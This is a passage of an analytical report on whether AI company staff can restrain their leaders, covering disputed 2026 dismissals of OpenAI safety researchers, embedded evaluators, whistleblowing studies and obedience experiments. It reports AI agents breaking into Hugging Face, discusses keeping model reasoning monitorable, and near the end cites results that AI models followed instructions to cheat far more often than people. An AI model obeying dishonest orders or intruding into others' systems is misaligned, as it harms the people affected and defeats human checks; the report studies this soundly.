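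Neither change affected OpenAI's main goal, building better models. In 2026, more than 1,000 employees of AI companies signed a petition, *Pacing the Frontier*, that backed a slower pace of development. Three researchers whom OpenAI later dismissed said that 394 of the signatories worked there, a group large enough to be hard for a leader to ignore or punish.

### The OpenAI dismissals of October 2026

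On 1 October 2026, a day after the news about Brockman's donation, The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three people who worked on safety. Researchers Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni had helped investigate how OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face that July. Jasmine Wang managed safety programmes and had coined "pacing", the term used in the petition.

OpenAI said the employees had mishandled sensitive information outside its established procedures. Nolan reported that they had allegedly given confidential material to an outside safety organisation, and that at least some of the information in the investigation concerned how OpenAI's infrastructure was designed. Such information might help a thief steal a model, even if the person who shared it only wanted advice.

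On 8 October, Korbak, Wang and Balesni published *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to the committees that oversee safety at OpenAI. The letter gave a separate explanation for each of the three.

Korbak was OpenAI's technical contact for METR, which the company had asked to investigate the break-in. He said OpenAI's head of safety told him in a meeting that the company no longer trusted him. A guard then took his badge and walked him out, he said. By his account, OpenAI told him verbally that the reason was how he had communicated with METR (Forlini, 2026, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*). He replied that talking to METR was his job. According to the letter, OpenAI was still writing its policies during the investigation, and he had tried to follow them as they stood.

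Balesni was working with other companies on commitments to keep AI models monitorable. Many models write out their reasoning before they act, so people or other programs can check it for signs of misbehaviour. Some new designs would make that reasoning harder to read, and a company that gives them up alone may fall behind, so Balesni had to talk to people at competing companies. He said he had removed sensitive details before sharing anything, checked with his managers, and discussed the work with board members and top executives.

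OpenAI told Wang that she had accessed an executive's email, a matter that didn't involve outsiders. She said that the company had given her access for recruiting and that the IT department hadn't removed it when she asked. The executive's messages appeared in her inbox mixed with her own. When she opened a sensitive one by accident, she told the executive within minutes.

All three denied leaking to The Information, a news site that had reported on 1 September that a technique behind OpenAI's Astra model raised security concerns. They wrote that the article had damaged their work on limits between companies. They also mentioned a rumour about a board-level memo, which they said OpenAI had never raised with them.

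OpenAI responded the next day that an investigation had found "a significant breach of trust" that went beyond what the three had disclosed, according to BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI researchers say they were fired over safety warnings* (2026). It denied that the dismissals had anything to do with safety concerns or speaking out, said it never dismissed anyone for raising concerns, and praised the three for their willingness to challenge ideas. It told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct with a number of violations, but did not link the dismissals to METR or the Hugging Face investigation.

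### Weighing the two accounts

The researchers say they acted in good faith and within the norms of the time, while OpenAI says they broke its policies. Both can be true at a company where people routinely do things the written rules forbid. At such a company, an executive can find a violation by almost anyone they want to dismiss.

If OpenAI told Korbak that he was losing his job over METR, as he says, its public statements leave out the reason it gave him. But he has no written record of the conversation, and the company may have meant one message to METR rather than his contact with it in general.

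Balesni believes that OpenAI dismissed them for putting safety ahead of its short-term interests, as ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reported. The petition counts somewhat against this, because hundreds of OpenAI employees had signed it and no report suggests that the company punished the others. But a leader who wanted to frighten the signatories might punish only a few prominent ones, and Wang would be an obvious choice because of her role in naming the idea.

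OpenAI's vagueness doesn't prove much either way. An employer that publicly discusses a former employee's misconduct can be sued, and describing leaked information may spread it further. But OpenAI could have given the three a written explanation in private, and nothing in the letter suggests that it did.

Only OpenAI's records could show how it treated other people who had shared similar material. If, for example, thirty employees had sent internal documents to outside researchers that summer and the company had dismissed only these three, the retaliation theory would look strong.

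The researchers cared more about the effect on their colleagues than about their own cases. They wrote that people still at OpenAI had become afraid to speak, and that if conduct that was normal a month earlier could now get someone fired, everyone had to guess where the limit was. In her own post, Wang warned employees who raised concerns or worked closely with outside safety groups that they could be next.

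Even if OpenAI's account is entirely true, staff could still become less willing to talk to outside evaluators. Suppose an employee has $4 million of unvested equity and talks to evaluators fifty times a year. If each conversation has a one in a thousand chance of later counting as a breach, the employee has about a 5% chance of dismissal each year, for an expected annual loss of roughly $195,000. The easiest way to reduce that risk is to have fewer conversations. A clear rule would remove most of it, even if the rule were just as strict, because the employee would know how to comply.

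There is little direct evidence that staff became more fearful. The claim comes from three people who had just lost their jobs and no longer saw their colleagues every day. They had probably heard from former colleagues, but frightened people are more likely than people who agree with the decision to contact someone who has just been dismissed.

The letter asked OpenAI to state clearly how employees may work with outside safety organisations. This was a sensible request, and OpenAI could have met it without discussing the three cases. Leaders who wanted to keep their staff nervous would prefer a vague rule, so a company's response to such a request may reveal more about its intentions than its statements about trust do.

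### Evaluators inside the companies

The three also feared that OpenAI would use their dismissals to stop working with METR. Altman had promised on 12 September to give independent evaluators lasting access of the kind employees have. In its reply to the letter, OpenAI said it was finalising contracts with outside assessors.

OpenAI kept that promise at least in part. *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which it published in November 2026, announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Balesni had been a founding member of Apollo. Each group works within an agreed scope and publishes its own findings, but OpenAI may redact confidential information and ask for delays. OpenAI gave METR this place inside the company about six weeks after dismissing an employee who says he lost his job over METR.

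This makes it less likely that OpenAI was trying to shut outsiders out, and more likely that it wanted to decide what they learned. That is reasonable up to a point, since somebody has to protect secrets, and a contract that names the people, the subject and the rules does so better than a researcher's judgment.

Anthropic had gone somewhat further in October, when *An update on independent evaluators* announced that six METR employees would have access like its own staff's. It compared them to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks. Anthropic can't veto their reports, though it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and weaker rights to publish.

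The comparison with banks makes Anthropic's arrangement with METR look stronger than it is. The law requires banks to let examiners in, but Anthropic invited METR and could presumably decline to renew the arrangement.

Redactions described as "narrow" can also remove important evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published in November, found that the company's models were improving much faster than before. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers speed up. That reason is plausible, but readers have to take METR's conclusion largely on trust.

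Embedded evaluators have some advantages over the remaining staff as a check on a company's leaders. They have no equity for the company to threaten, and their careers don't depend on its chief executive. Their number also needn't fall when AI takes over the research. Six outsiders can see only a little in a company of 3,000 employees, but they could talk to every employee each week if only twenty remained.

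Evaluators know less than employees do, though. In the earlier example of a chief executive who wants a model to give slanted advice, an evaluator might test the model for dangerous capabilities and never think to ask it about AI regulation. One of the research directors, who had seen the list of preferred answers, could tell the evaluator where to look. Evaluators and staff are therefore most useful together, but staff need to feel safe talking to evaluators.

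The Korbak case could discourage staff from talking to evaluators. If the new agreements let evaluators speak to staff in private and forbid the company to punish anyone for what they say, employees would have someone they could safely tell about their concerns without disclosing secrets outside the company. If the agreements only grant access to documents and models, employees with concerns will be no better off.

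### Objections that leave no trace

Most disputes between staff and leaders never become public. Those that do usually come out when somebody resigns, loses their job or talks to a journalist. In private, a manager may tell an engineer that an objection would be bad for the team, and the engineer may drop it. A leader may also drop a plan because it would make the staff furious, without ever announcing it.

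The number of disputed dismissals in the news doesn't show how well staff restrain a company's leaders. Suppose 100 employees at one company have serious concerns. Ninety keep quiet, eight object but back down after a talk with their manager, and the company dismisses two. At a second company, all 100 object, and the leaders quietly change course for 98 of them and dismiss two for unrelated misconduct. Newspapers would report two disputed dismissals at each company, even though staff hardly restrain the leaders at the first and restrain them almost every time at the second.

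The known cases also come mostly from people who could risk a dispute with their employer. A researcher with savings and several job offers can publish a letter after being dismissed. A contractor who tests models for a modest wage, or an employee whose visa depends on the job, has much less reason to try. The public record may therefore overstate how brave AI staff are and how harsh leaders usually need to be.

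Embedded evaluators could collect some of the missing evidence by asking every employee twice a year, in confidence, whether they had held back a concern and why, and publishing only the totals. A jump in the number who said they had held back after a dismissal would be far better evidence of a chilling effect than anything the people involved can say. The evaluators would have to start asking while the company is still large, because in a staff of twenty the leaders might guess who had answered yes.

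## Statistical studies of equity, secrecy and reporting in ordinary companies

AI companies have had too few public disputes with their staff to measure how much equity or secrecy discourages reporting. Researchers can compare hundreds of frauds and thousands of safety complaints at ordinary companies. Their studies give fairly good evidence that employees report more when dismissal would harm them less or when they can earn money by reporting, and weaker evidence that equity discourages reporting.

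### Who exposes corporate fraud

Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2010), in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, tried to find out who first revealed each of 216 alleged frauds. They started with shareholder lawsuits from 1996 to 2004 against American companies with at least $750 million of assets, and dropped those that courts had dismissed or that had settled for less than $3 million. For each remaining case, they read roughly 800 news articles.

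The company's own managers or directors revealed 64 of the frauds. Employees exposed 26 of the other 152, or 17%, more than any other group. Short sellers, who profit when a share price falls, exposed about 14%, journalists 13%, and the SEC 7%.

Employees may have exposed more fraud than Dyck and colleagues credited them with. They credited a journalist whenever an article named no source, so a secret tip from an employee counted as the journalist's discovery. They also credited The Wall Street Journal with exposing Enron, although many people think of Sherron Watkins, an Enron employee, as the whistleblower.

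The study's main weakness is that it includes only discovered frauds. If employees kept quiet about another 200 frauds that nobody found, they exposed 26 of 416, or about 6%. But the data also leave out any fraud that a company stopped early because an employee complained to a manager. The 17% therefore describes how discovered frauds were exposed, and is weak evidence of how likely an employee is to speak up.

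Dyck and colleagues think that several employees know about almost any fraud, which allows a rough guess at that likelihood. If ten people knew about each of the 216 frauds and decided independently whether to expose it, each had about a 1.3% chance of doing so. That is near the 2% used earlier to illustrate the arithmetic of small numbers, but it depends on the guess of ten.

More than a third of the employees who spoke stayed anonymous. In 82% of the cases with a named employee, the employee said they had lost their job, quit under pressure or had their duties changed significantly. This figure probably overstates the risk for a typical employee, because some of these people may have gone public only after the company dismissed them. Nearly a third of the named cases included a lawsuit for wrongful dismissal, and Dyck and colleagues could not tell whether the reporting or the dismissal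 came first.

Money seems to have persuaded some people to accept the risk. Under the False Claims Act, someone who exposes a fraud against the US government can receive 15% to 30% of the money recovered. Three of the whistleblowers' cases brought awards of $35 million, $35 million and $70 million. Such awards are most likely in healthcare, where the government pays many of the bills. Employees exposed 7 of the 17 healthcare frauds (41%), compared with 19 of the 135 frauds in other industries (14%).

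Seventeen cases are not many, and healthcare workers may differ from other people in ways unrelated to money. Dyck and colleagues still found the difference after allowing for how heavily the government regulated each industry and how many layers of management its companies had. *Cash-for-information whistleblower programs* (Dey, Heese and Pérez-Cavazos, 2021) has a better comparison, because it looks at what happened after some appeals court decisions increased the rewards. Employees filed more lawsuits, and the government chose to join a larger share of them, so the extra suits were probably not just attempts to get rich.

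An AI company that sells to the government could face such a lawsuit. A research director might be able to claim a reward by proving that the chief executive knowingly sold government customers slanted advice and that this broke the terms of the sale. But someone who warns about a dangerous test usually can't, because the company hasn't taken public money by fraud.

Legal protection had less visible results. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 gave employees of listed companies new protection against dismissal, yet employees' share of the discoveries fell from 18% before the law to 13% afterwards. Part of this drop came from a rise in auditors' share from 6% to 24%, which pushed down everyone else's. Excluding auditors, employees' share fell from 20% to 17%, and the second figure is based on only five cases.

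### Stock options and silence

A stock option is a right to buy a share later at a set price. It is worthless if the share price stays below that price, so employees with options lose money when someone reveals that their company has exaggerated its profits. Call, Kedia and Rajgopal (2016), in *Rank and file employees and the discovery of misreporting*, asked whether companies that misreport grant more options to ordinary staff, and whether those grants are associated with less whistleblowing.

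The study compared 663 American companies that faced a total of 784 shareholder lawsuits between 1996 and 2011 with others that nobody had accused. The table shows the average grants to ordinary staff, as Posner (2016) reported them.

| Companies and period | Options granted, as a share of all the company's shares |
|---|---|
| Accused companies, before the misreporting | 2.17% |
| Accused companies, during the misreporting | 2.49% |
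| Accused companies, after it came out | 1.67% |
| Other companies | 1.62% |

During the misreporting, option grants at the accused companies were 0.87 percentage points higher than at the others. Only 0.32 points of that gap appeared with the misreporting, and the rest was there before it began. The fall in grants afterwards was larger, but a company in a scandal may cut them for many reasons.

The link with whistleblowing looks stronger. Companies where an employee blew the whistle had granted staff options on 1.37% of their shares during the misreporting, compared with 2.44% at companies where nobody did. In total, staff held options on 3.47% of the shares at companies with a whistleblower and 6.14% at those without one.

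In Athens CEO's *New Research from Columbia Business School Explains Why There Are So Few Whistle-blowers* (2016), Rajgopal said that even a small increase in such incentives can make an employee less likely to report. The paper was more cautious, calling its evidence circumstantial because nobody could observe why employees spoke up or stayed silent. Sloan's *Discussion of: Rank and file employees and the discovery of misreporting* also considered the evidence circumstantial and found some of the results puzzling.

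Companies might have granted extra options for other reasons. A company short of cash may both exaggerate its profits and pay people in options. Leaders who know their shares are overpriced may also see options as a cheap way to pay. Industry might also explain some of the difference in whistleblowing, since software companies have traditionally granted many options, and few of their frauds would earn an employee a reward under the False Claims Act.

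Holderness, Huffman and Lewis-Western (2019), in *Rank and File Equity Compensation and Earnings Management*, found that companies which increased their staff's options also did more to manage their earnings, through business decisions such as when to spend money. Neither a shortage of cash nor overpriced shares explained this link, which was weaker where outsiders monitored the company more closely.

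This makes Call and colleagues' interpretation somewhat more plausible, but Holderness and colleagues measured earnings management, not silence. Staff with options may help raise the share price because they want it to rise, without anyone trying to buy their silence, and that would serve a leader's purposes just as well.

The sums also seem too small to silence many people. Suppose a company is worth $2 billion and has 10,000 employees. An extra 0.87% of its shares comes to $17.4 million, or $1,740 per employee, and options to buy those shares are worth less. The explanation is more plausible if the company gave most of the extra options to the few who knew about the fraud, but we can't tell from company-wide averages whether it did.

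Options can discourage an employee from speaking out even if the company would never find out who spoke, whereas the threat in OpenAI's exit papers depended on the company finding out. In the speaking-out inequality, the loss from a fall in the share price belongs in *C*, the costs that come without any punishment. Neither anonymity nor laws against retaliation reduce this loss.

Vesting might matter more than the size of the grant. Someone whose options vest in a month has a strong reason to wait before reporting misconduct, and that reason is gone once the options vest. But Call and colleagues could not examine vesting, as *How Stock Options Influence Whistleblowing Intentions* notes.

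### A softer landing after dismissal

Unemployment benefits make losing a job less expensive, so if fear of dismissal keeps people quiet, raising benefits should lead to more reports. Heese and Pérez-Cavazos (2021), in *The effect of retaliation costs on employee whistleblowing*, tested this by checking whether large increases in benefits were followed by more complaints to the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the US regulator of workplace safety.

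OSHA is a good place to study employee reporting because more than half of its inspections start with an employee's complaint, according to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *How Racial Disparities Affect the Processing of Whistleblower Complaints* (2025). Workers can see a missing guard rail and may fall because of it, while accounting fraud is harder to spot and mostly hurts other people.

After benefits rose, employees filed more complaints about their workplaces. OSHA also found more violations and imposed more penalties, so many of the additional complaints must have been justified. The increase was concentrated at companies with poor employee relations, weak internal controls and little monitoring, where retaliation is more likely.

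The main reason to doubt this result is that benefits don't rise at random. Politicians who raise them may also encourage workers to complain in other ways, or may be responding to an economic slump that makes workplaces more dangerous. The effect was concentrated at companies where staff had most to fear, which fits the retaliation explanation better than either of these, although badly run companies probably also have more hazards to report.

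Protection against dismissal seems to help too. *Legal Protection Against Retaliatory Firing Improves Workplace Safety* (Johnson, Schwab and Koval, 2024) studied a rule that courts in many states adopted in the late twentieth century. It stopped employers from firing people for whistleblowing or for claiming compensation after an injury. Injuries fell substantially, and the spread of the rule explains 14% of the fall in fatal injury rates between 1979 and 1994. Whistleblowing may account for only part of the effect, because the rule also protected people who claimed compensation, which made injuries more expensive for employers.

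Johnson and colleagues also found that statutory protection improved safety only when employers faced strong enough penalties for violating it. How well SB 53 protects AI staff may therefore depend on how much a company must pay for retaliating, including any damages a court awards to the employee.

### What people disclosed when NDAs became narrower

From 2019, three US states stopped companies from using NDAs to hide unlawful conduct at work. *Nondisclosure Agreements and Externalities from Silence* (Sockin, Sojourner and Starr, 2026) examined how reviews on Glassdoor, where people rate their employers, changed after these laws.

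In an earlier version of their paper, Sockin and colleagues reported that average ratings fell by about 5%, which would lower a company's rating from 3.5 stars out of five to about 3.3. Reviews contained more criticism, federal agencies received more complaints about work, and critical reviewers became less likely to hide identifying details.

But the laws also strengthened protection against retaliation, so it is hard to say how much the NDAs had mattered. People might have become more willing to identify themselves because they no longer feared being sued, or because they no longer feared being fired. News about the laws may also have reminded people that they had something to complain about.

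Later studies reached similar conclusions. *Building Human Capital* cites Cheng and colleagues (2025), who found that limits on NDAs led to many more OSHA inspections started by whistleblowers. *Non-Disclosure Agreement and the Market for Talent*, an early draft by deHaan, Wang and colleagues (2026), found that workplaces became safer and companies filled vacancies more quickly after such limits. These results cover more serious matters than online reviews do. But they also depend on states' decisions to limit NDAs, so the problem of the bundled laws remains.

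The results probably have little bearing on trade secrets. The laws let people talk about unlawful conduct such as harassment or unpaid wages, but companies could still forbid almost everything an AI researcher would need to disclose about a dangerous but lawful test.

### What AI staff know about their own channels

Legal protection is of little use to people who don't know it exists. Heese and Leonelli (2025) note in *The Effects of Regulators Press Releases on Employee Whistleblowing* that employees are often unaware of regulators' whistleblower programmes, or doubt that a regulator would investigate. AI staff may be better informed than most, but there seems to be no published survey with a stated sample that shows how many know their company's reporting channels or would use them.

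AIWI, a non-profit that works to protect whistleblowers in AI, has begun such a survey with Coventry University. Employees of Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic and Meta can answer anonymously. The questions cover what concerns they might raise, what stops them from doing so and which reporting channels they know about. AIWI plans to publish a report.

The respondents will be volunteers, so the results will need careful reading. People with a grievance have more reason to respond than contented colleagues, while the most frightened may not dare to. Respondents can also leave out their employer's name, which would make it hard to tell whether one company's staff are much less informed than another's. A random sample would be much better, but it would need a staff list, which only the companies have.

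Surveys of the AI companies themselves are easier to find. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from AI, asked them in *Indicator Whistleblowing policies* (2025) whom employees can report to and whether former staff and contractors have fewer rights. Its *Indicator Whistleblowing Policy Transparency* (2025) found that OpenAI had published its whistleblowing policy, while Anthropic had described its reporting channels and planned to publish more. The institute surveyed companies again for its *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), which included 16 questions about whistleblowing.

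A company can answer all of these questions well even if its staff don't trust the policy. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* points out that OpenAI's reporting channels ran through its legal team, which would also have to defend the company against a complaint. For that reason, an employee who knows exactly where to report might decide not to.

Some staff at AI companies have already been willing to raise concerns through the press, where the law protects them least. AIWI counted sixteen cases between March 2025 and February 2026 in which insiders did so anonymously. It also counted six people who had put their names to disclosures about AI companies, some of them over many years. These counts can't show which channel staff prefer, because reports to a manager or a regulator usually stay private.

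On the day of its release in July 2026, the petition *Pacing the Frontier* had 1,134 signatories, of whom 267 (24%) were anonymous, according to a copy of the list by akrolsmir (2026). Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic's chief executive and OpenAI's chief scientist had both signed. If nearly a quarter of the signatories withheld their names from a statement that some of their own leaders supported, many more might do so when accusing a leader of something. But some may simply have wanted to avoid attention online, and the list gives no information about the thousands of employees who didn't sign.

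### How far the results carry over to AI companies

Most of these studies concern conduct that was already illegal. An employee who reports a fraud or an unsafe machine can point to a rule, and a regulator has the power to act. Many also fear being held liable, which Dyck and colleagues thought played a part in 35% of the cases where employees exposed a fraud. Someone who worries about a lawful but dangerous test has none of these reasons to speak, so employees may report such tests less often than the employees in these studies reported wrongdoing. But a person who believes that a model could kill thousands of people may care far more about stopping it than a bookkeeper cares about false invoices.

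AI researchers also have much more equity than the employees in these studies. Dyck and colleagues found no sign that large option holdings made employees more likely to expose fraud, but they counted a company's holdings as large if the average was more than $6,699 per employee. Kokotajlo had about $2 million at stake when he left OpenAI, roughly 300 times as much. The study doesn't show how equity worth that much affects people. It could make them far more afraid of losing it, or rich enough not to care about losing whatever is still at stake.

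Top AI researchers also have better outside options than the workers in these studies, which should make them more willing to report. An extra $100 a week for six months, or $2,600, may matter a great deal to a warehouse worker and hardly at all to a researcher with $1 million of unvested shares, who would rely on another company's job offer instead. If automation ends those offers, Heese and Pérez-Cavazos's result suggests that researchers will report less, and no realistic unemployment benefit could make up for the loss.

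None of the companies in these studies had automated most of its workforce, so the studies can't show what happens when only twenty people know what a company is doing. The closest evidence comes from Dyck and colleagues, who found that employees exposed a smaller share of frauds in industries where companies had more layers of management between the chief executive and ordinary staff, perhaps because those employees saw less of what the executives did. The finding rests on 26 frauds exposed by employees and on management layers measured by industry, not by company.

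It is unclear what this implies for a highly automated company. Twenty people who work directly with the chief executive might see more than thousands of employees did before. But if AI agents do the work between the chief executive and the staff, the staff could see as little as a clerk at the bottom of a large bureaucracy, with no colleagues in the middle to notice anything.

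## Experiments on divided tasks, rotation and orders given to machines

In laboratory experiments, volunteers refused harmful tasks less often when someone else did the worst part. Corrupt deals became rarer when people kept changing partners. AI models obeyed dishonest instructions much more often than people did.

### Helping while someone else gives the shocks

In 1961 and 1962 the psychologist Stanley Milgram invited volunteers to Yale University for what he said was a study of memory. His article *The Perils of Obedience* describes how each volunteer, the "teacher", watched an experimenter strap another man into a chair and attach an electrode to his wrist. The teacher then sat at a panel of 30 switches labelled from 15 to 450 volts, tested the man's memory of word pairs, and gave him a stronger shock after every mistake.

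The man was an actor and received no shocks, but the teacher heard him grunt at 75 volts, demand to leave at 150 and scream at 285. Soon afterwards he fell silent. Whenever the teacher hesitated, the experimenter told them to go on.

Milgram tried more than twenty versions of his obedience experiment, and *Meta-Milgram* (Haslam, Loughnan and Perry, 2014) collected the results. In the standard version, 25 of 40 volunteers continued to 450 volts. When the man supposedly being shocked also mentioned heart trouble, 26 of 40 did. In another version, the volunteer only read out the words while a second teacher, who secretly worked for Milgram, gave the shocks, and 37 of 40 continued to the end. Milgram wrote that these volunteers excused themselves by saying the man at the switch was responsible.

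These volunteers knew as much about the man's suffering as the others did, so dividing the task changed only their part in it. A need-to-know rule at an AI company could also hide the harm from employees, so the experiment may understate how much a leader gains by dividing the work. But the volunteers may have thought it pointless to stop reading because another teacher could have taken over. That reason wouldn't apply to a release approver whose signature the company needs.

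Haslam and colleagues pooled data on 740 people from 21 versions of Milgram's obedience experiment. They found that people in the supporting role were more likely to obey, even after allowing for other differences between the versions, but only 40 of the 740 had that role.

Volunteers refused more often when they were close to the victim. When the man was in another room and didn't cry out, 26 of 40 went to the end. Only 16 did when he sat in the same room, and 12 when they had to hold his hand on a metal plate. The people a dangerous AI model might hurt are usually far away and silent, so employees may find it easier to go along with the harm.

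Volunteers were much more likely to stop when they saw others refuse. When two other teachers, both working for Milgram, refused to continue, 36 of 40 volunteers also stopped before the end. The volunteers had no long friendship with these two, so people can refuse together without one, at least once somebody has started. A single refusal may not be enough, because seeing one person refuse had no apparent effect in a later replication quoted by Econlib (2017). That gives a leader one more reason to punish the first objector before a second one speaks.

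### Doubts about Milgram's results

Some of Milgram's volunteers suspected that the shocks were fake. *Unpublished data from Stanley Milgram's experiments cast doubt on his claims* (Dolan, 2019) describes an analysis of 656 questionnaires that volunteers filled in afterwards. Those who believed the man was in pain were two and a half times as likely to defy the experimenter. According to Perry and colleagues' *Credibility and Incredulity in Milgram's Obedience Experiments*, the believers also gave lower shocks on average in 18 of 23 versions of the experiment.

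If so, people may be readier to refuse real harm than Milgram's totals suggest. But participants who had just gone to 450 volts had a good reason to say they had never believed the shocks were real. In *True believers*, Doris, Niemi and Machery (2024) argue that disbelief cannot easily explain what people did in the original experiments and their many replications. Disbelief could explain the result for the supporting role only if more people saw through the deception in that version than in the standard one.

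Haslam and colleagues note that on the tapes the experimenter often pressed people harder than the published procedure allowed. He may have pressed harder in some versions than in others, so the direction of the difference between 26 and 37 is more reliable than its exact size.

The volunteers also broke the rules. *Audio tapes reveal mass rule-breaking in Milgram's obedience experiments* (Petrova, 2026) reports on a study of 136 recorded sessions by David Kaposi and David Sumeghy. People who obeyed to the end broke the memory test's procedure in 48.4% of their shock sequences, while those who eventually refused broke it in 30.6% of theirs before refusing. The obedient volunteers' most common violation was reading the next question over the man's screams, so he could not have heard it. They kept giving shocks even though they were no longer properly running the test that was supposed to justify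 them. A release approver who no longer reads the test results but keeps signing would be doing something similar.

Another explanation is that people obeyed because they dreaded confronting the experimenter in person. *Becoming a teacher can reduce obedience compared to being solely an examiner* (Grzyb and Dolinski, 2025) cites an analysis that supports this. In versions of the experiment where volunteers could stop without a direct clash, about 11% went to the end, compared with about 55% where stopping required one. The versions differed in other ways too, but the large gap suggests that a company should block releases unless people approve them. An employee could then refuse by not signing, without contradicting the chief executive in a meeting.

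Grzyb and Dolinski also ran a shortened version of the experiment that stopped at 150 volts. In the ordinary role, 36 of 40 volunteers went that far. The number was 31 of 40 when volunteers first taught the man the words, a step meant to make them feel responsible for his mistakes. The difference could easily be due to chance, but the high totals suggest that people today are not much more willing to refuse than in the original experiment.

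Using real shocks avoids the problem of participants doubting that anyone is being hurt. Caspar, Ioumpa and colleagues (2022), in *Commanding or Being a Simple Intermediary*, put one volunteer in a brain scanner and attached electrodes to another's hand. The person in the scanner could earn a little money by ordering a third person, or a robot, to give the other volunteer a mildly painful shock. In some rounds they only passed on the experimenter's orders. In both roles, brain regions linked to empathy were less active than in people who had pressed the button themselves in an earlier study. This fits Milgram's result, but the study had only 23 usable scans and doesn't show that anyone became less willing to refuse.

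### Who gets the blame

Dividing a task can also protect the person who wanted it done. In *Shifting the Blame* (Bartling and Fischbacher, 2012), four students in Zurich shared 20 points, each worth about $2.40. One student, the dictator, could give everybody five points, or give nine each to themselves and a partner and one each to the other two. The dictator could also make the partner choose instead. Afterwards, one of the two remaining students could pay a point to take up to seven points away from the others.

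Dictators who chose the unfair split themselves lost an average of 4.27 points in punishment. If they left the decision to a partner who chose the unfair split, they lost 1.31 points and the partner lost 3.96. Dictators seem to have expected this, since 17% handed over the decision when nobody could punish them, compared with 56% when somebody could. Handing over the decision also earned them the most, an average of 5.93 points, compared with 4.80 for choosing the fair split and 4.73 for choosing the unfair split themselves.

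When the partners could be punished, 12 of the 20 who received the decision chose the fair split, even though it gave them four fewer points. When they could not be punished, only one of six did. The samples are small, but the results suggest that subordinates restrain a leader better when they expect to answer for the result. A leader who hands an unpleasant decision to an employee escapes much of the blame, but also gives that employee a reason to refuse.

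People can be blamed even when they had no real choice. Oexl (2013) found in *Shifting the Blame to a Powerless Intermediary* that dictators still escaped some punishment when the intermediary could choose only between two unfair outcomes. But delegating the announcement of a decision can backfire. Garofalo and Rott found in *Shifting blame* that when a spokesperson announced an unfair decision, people punished both the spokesperson and the decision maker more. A chief executive may therefore gain more by letting a subordinate make an unfair decision than by having one announce it.

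It is less clear whether delegating to a machine would shift as much blame as delegating to a person. Bartling and Fischbacher let some dictators leave the decision to a die. If the die produced the unfair split, the dictator lost 2.98 points, less than for choosing that split directly but more than twice as much as when a partner chose it. However, *Hiding Behind Machines* (2021) found signs that observers judge people more leniently after a bad outcome if they delegated to a machine rather than a person. An AI system that seems to make decisions may attract more of the blame than a die does.

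### Changing partners

Moving staff between posts might make them less likely to help with something corrupt, even if dividing their work makes them less likely to refuse. Abbink tested the effect of rotation with a bribery game at the University of Bonn, and reported the results in *Staff Rotation* (1999), published in 2004 as *Staff rotation as an anti-corruption policy*. Half of the participants played firms and half played officials, and their instructions never mentioned bribery.

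In each of 30 rounds, a firm could offer an official up to nine talers, the game's currency. The official received three times whatever they accepted, then chose between an honest option and a corrupt one. The honest option paid each player 36 talers. The corrupt option paid the firm 56 and the official 30, and took three talers from each of the 16 other people in the session. Every accepted bribe carried a 0.3% chance that both players would be thrown out of the game and lose all their earnings from it.

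Returning the favour cost an official six talers, so the main selfish reason to do it was to get another bribe from the same firm later. When firms and officials stayed in fixed pairs, firms offered 2.93 talers on average and officials chose the corrupt option in 43.3% of rounds. When the computer paired them at random every round, the average offer fell to 1.65 talers and corrupt choices fell to 14.3%. Officials who received an offer were also less likely to return the favour when pairs were random.

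Later experiments found much the same among officials, but not always among firms. *Committed to Reciprocate on a Bribe or Blow the Whistle* (Fisar, Krčál and colleagues, 2020) found that rotation did not reduce the share of firms offering bribes, though officials accepted fewer of them and made fewer harmful decisions. In *Staff Rotation as an Anti-Corruption Policy in China and in Germany*, officials in both countries more often took bribes without returning the favour when they faced strangers.

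Rotation could therefore make the remaining staff a stronger check. Suppose a chief executive promises a promotion to the person who reads the AI agents' logs, in return for ignoring some of them. If someone else takes over the logs in three months, the chief executive has to make the same offer to a stranger, who may report it.

But rotation also breaks up the ties that help people refuse together. Suppose three release approvers will each withhold their signature only if they think there is at least a 50% chance that both of the others will too. After two years together, each might think either colleague is 90% likely to refuse, which makes the chance that both will 81%. Among new colleagues, the estimate might be 60% for each and 36% for both, so all three would sign.

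None of these experiments tests this second effect, because they measure only bribery. The nearest evidence comes from games that Abbink reviewed, in which group members can pay into a fund that benefits everybody. Each giver gets back less than they put in. Joint refusal is similar, since each person would like the others to take the risk. Fixed groups gave more than strangers in several experiments, strangers gave more in one, and another found no significant difference. The games did not include a boss who could punish players for contributing.

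Results from Milgram's 36 volunteers suggest that rotation would do less harm to refusals that begin openly. It may do more harm to refusals planned in secret, because each person has to trust the others before anyone has acted. Much also depends on who decides the moves. A timetable fixed in advance breaks up objectors and corrupt pairs alike, but a leader who can move people at will can separate two objectors and leave a corrupt pair together.

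### Orders given to machines

A leader whose staff might refuse an order can give it to an AI system instead, provided that the AI obeys. *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) compared how people and AI models responded to dishonest instructions.

The experiments used a game in which participants saw ten rolls of a die on a screen and reported each result. They earned one cent for every point they reported. An honest participant earned 35 cents, while someone who reported a six every time earned 60. For the comparison, 390 people wrote instructions for an agent who would report on their behalf. Another 975 people acted as human agents and earned money by following the instructions.

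When told to cheat as much as possible in the dice game, GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet complied 98% of the time, and Llama 3.3 complied 79%. Human agents complied with only about 25% to 40% of such instructions across the dice game and a second game about tax. In the tax game, participants earned money by sorting numbers and then declared their income, 35% of which went to the Red Cross. The models complied less often in the tax game, about 60% of the time, perhaps because their training covered tax evasion more than misreported dice.

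The gap between people and AI agents widens when an order needs several of them to comply. If five people must all comply, and each does so 40% of the time independently of the others, the order succeeds about 1% of the time. With five AI agents that each independently comply 98% of the time, it succeeds about 90% of the time. Copies of one model would probably obey or refuse together, which would bring the figure closer to 98%.

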